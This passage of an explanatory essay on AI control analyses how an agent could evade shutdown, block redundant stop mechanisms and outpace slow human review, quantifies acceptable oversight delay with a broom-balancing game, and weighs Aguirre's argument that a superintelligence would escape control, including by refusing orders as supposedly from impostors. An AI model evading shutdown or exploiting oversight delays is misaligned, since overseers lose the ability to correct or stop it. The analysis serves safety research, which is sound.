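| **The process evades shutdown at the last moment** | No equivalent | The agent notices the stop signal and acts before it takes effect |

Only the last two items on the list require the process to have goals. An ordinary program can switch to a backup route or run a routine when it receives a stop signal, but only because somebody programmed it to do so, whereas an agent could find a route that nobody had built in.

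In the other five rows, a goal affects when the failure happens. Suppose a company has two separate ways to stop a process, and each fails by accident once in 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000 attempts. But an agent that can block both methods and wants to keep working may block both every time. A second safeguard adds much less protection when the failures share a cause, such as the agent's objective.

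An analyst who fills in the agent's objective as "complete the assigned task" may stop looking for scenarios that only another goal would produce. Listing several candidate goals and repeating the analysis for each is safer. The analyst should specify the action set first, because a limit on what the agent can do holds whatever its objective is. Carlucci and colleagues warn that different analysts would probably draw different control structures from the same documents, and adding objectives and action sets would give them more to disagree about.

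### A correct command that comes too late

Delay can make a controller fail even if the process obeys every command. In one of Carlucci and colleagues' scenarios, the safety team correctly orders an agent to stop, but only after the agent has produced harmful output. The team may have had to wait for an internal decision, or the warning may have reached it too late. By then, automated systems may already have spread the agent's code.

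At the generic developer, people review a suspicious case roughly half an hour after the agent's session ends. An agent acting every ten seconds for an hour would take 360 actions before that half-hour wait began. The monitor's risk score may also arrive after a reviewer has accepted the code. Carlucci and colleagues conclude that the delay in detecting and stopping an action must be shorter than the agent's operational "velocity". Taken literally, this compares a time with a speed, so an engineer can't use it to work out how much delay is acceptable.

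A game can provide a number if the engineer knows how the process behaves. In the broom example, x' = x + u + w, let the hand push with a strength of at most 1 and the opponent with at most 0.5. Without delay, the hand can recover from any lean below 0.5. Now suppose the hand can't respond until a time τ has passed. If the broom starts upright and the opponent pushes steadily in one direction, the lean at that moment is

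x(τ) = 0.5(e^τ − 1)

The lean reaches 0.5 when e^τ = 2, which is a delay of τ = ln 2, or about 0.693. From that lean, the hand can't bring the broom back upright if the opponent keeps pushing. After any longer delay, the opponent can make the broom fall. A hand that responds at exactly 0.69 is just in time, because the lean is then 0.497.

If the broom is already leaning, the hand has less time to act. After a delay τ, the hand can guarantee recovery only if the starting lean was below e^(−τ) − 0.5.

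| Delay before the first response | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Starting lean must be below** | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.05 | No safe lean |

If the opponent's maximum strength is W, the hand can recover an upright broom only when the delay τ is shorter than ln(1/W). This limit is 2.3 for a strength of 0.1 and 0.11 for a strength of 0.9. It also applies if every correction is late, not just the first, because the effect of a push grows from W to We^τ before the correction takes effect, and the hand can counter at most 1. If the whole process ran ten times as fast, the acceptable delay would be ten times shorter.

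The process's information and its model of the controller matter here because the worst case requires a steady push for the whole delay, which an undirected disturbance may not supply. A draught of strength 0.5 that reversed direction every 0.1 time units would leave the broom leaning by less than 0.08 after 0.7 units. An opponent that knew when the hand couldn't respond could push one way for the whole interval.

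Carlucci and colleagues suggest slowing the agent down or holding back its outputs until oversight catches up. Slowing the agent makes the existing delay less dangerous. Holding back outputs can remove the danger from those outputs, because they have no effect until the check is complete. Both measures make the agent less useful.

Nobody has the numbers to apply this formula to a real coding agent. The damage might not grow exponentially, and there may be no known limit on how much one action can do. The calculation does show that an engineer who knows review takes 30 minutes would also have to measure how much harm can happen in that time and how much of it the controller can later undo.

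### Would a superintelligence win the game?

The physicist Anthony Aguirre argued in *Control Inversion* (2025) that control of a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, would be adversarial, and that people would lose control and end up controlled by the AI. Barrett and colleagues cite him for several ways this could happen. The AI may act too fast for people to correct it, or people may understand it too poorly to intervene effectively. It might also refuse a genuine order by claiming that the order came from an impostor. Barrett and colleagues add that controllers who can't react in time would have to predict the AI's actions, and would probably do so badly.

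The delay calculation supports the part of this argument about speed. But an adversarial relationship doesn't by itself determine who wins. In the chauffeur game, the pedestrian always wants to escape, yet the driver can guarantee capture if the capture distance is large enough. Aguirre's conclusion therefore depends on whether a superintelligence would have actions, information or speed that no controller could match or restrict.

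One reply is that less capable controllers already manage more capable systems. Barrett and colleagues give the example of a chief executive who directs thousands of people who together can do far more than any executive could. They acknowledge that an AI may differ from such an organisation in speed, how hard it optimises, and how widely it can deceive. Employees can also report on one another and often have conflicting interests, which gives the executive an advantage that an AI's controllers might lack.

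The law of requisite variety, from the British cybernetician W. Ross Ashby (1956), gives a more general way to compare a controller with its opponent. Under this law, a controller needs enough different responses to deal with the disturbances it faces. Suppose a disturbance can take 12 forms and the controller has four responses. If any given response leads to a different outcome for each form, the controller can't reduce the number of possible outcomes below 12/4 = 3. It would need at least 12 responses to produce the same outcome every time.

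Like minimax, this law doesn't depend on the motives behind the disturbance, though those motives affect how often the regulator fails. A regulator that can handle nine of ten equally likely disturbances fails one time in ten when they occur at random, but an opponent that knows about the tenth can make it fail every time.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) includes requisite variety among its four requirements for being in control, and treats timing as part of it. A thermostat that measures the temperature once a year lacks requisite variety, however powerful its heater is. By this standard, a controller that reviews an agent's work too slowly also lacks requisite variety, just like one with too few possible responses.

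A controller can satisfy Ashby's law by reducing how many kinds of disturbance reach the system, as well as by having more ways to respond. The heating gate, for example, accepted only eight settings, so a more intelligent agent would still have had only those eight, provided that it couldn't get round the gate. The law therefore favours Aguirre less than it seems to, although a superintelligence could probably find more ways to disturb a system than people could find ways to respond.

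This works best for narrow jobs. Chin and colleagues describe a trade-off between variety and alignment, in which rules that keep a subordinate system in line usually also limit what it can do. A delivery company that dictated every turn would have more control over its drivers, but they might not be able to get around a closed road. People who wanted a superintelligence to solve open-ended problems would have to allow a much wider range of actions than the landlord did.

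Chin and colleagues also question whether people need to control an AI's actions at all. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. The delivery company controls its deliveries without steering the trucks. Similarly, people might still be able to set and achieve their goals even if they can't direct everything an AI does. People could also lose control without any adversary, for example if an AI far below superintelligence disrupted their food supply.

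This definition shows that direct control over an AI isn't always necessary, but much of Aguirre's argument still holds. Chin and colleagues also require a working control loop, the ability to set and change goals, and subordinate systems whose goals are sufficiently aligned with those of the whole. The company can leave the steering to its drivers because they are willing to deliver the parcels. A superintelligence that opposed people's goals would not meet the alignment requirement, and people would again need some way to restrict it.

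No one has been able to test these arguments on a superintelligence. Barrett and colleagues say that there can't yet be evidence that their framework would apply to one, and they accept that there may be no effective control structure. In that case, they suggest that modelling the system could still help its designers recognise that they shouldn't build it.
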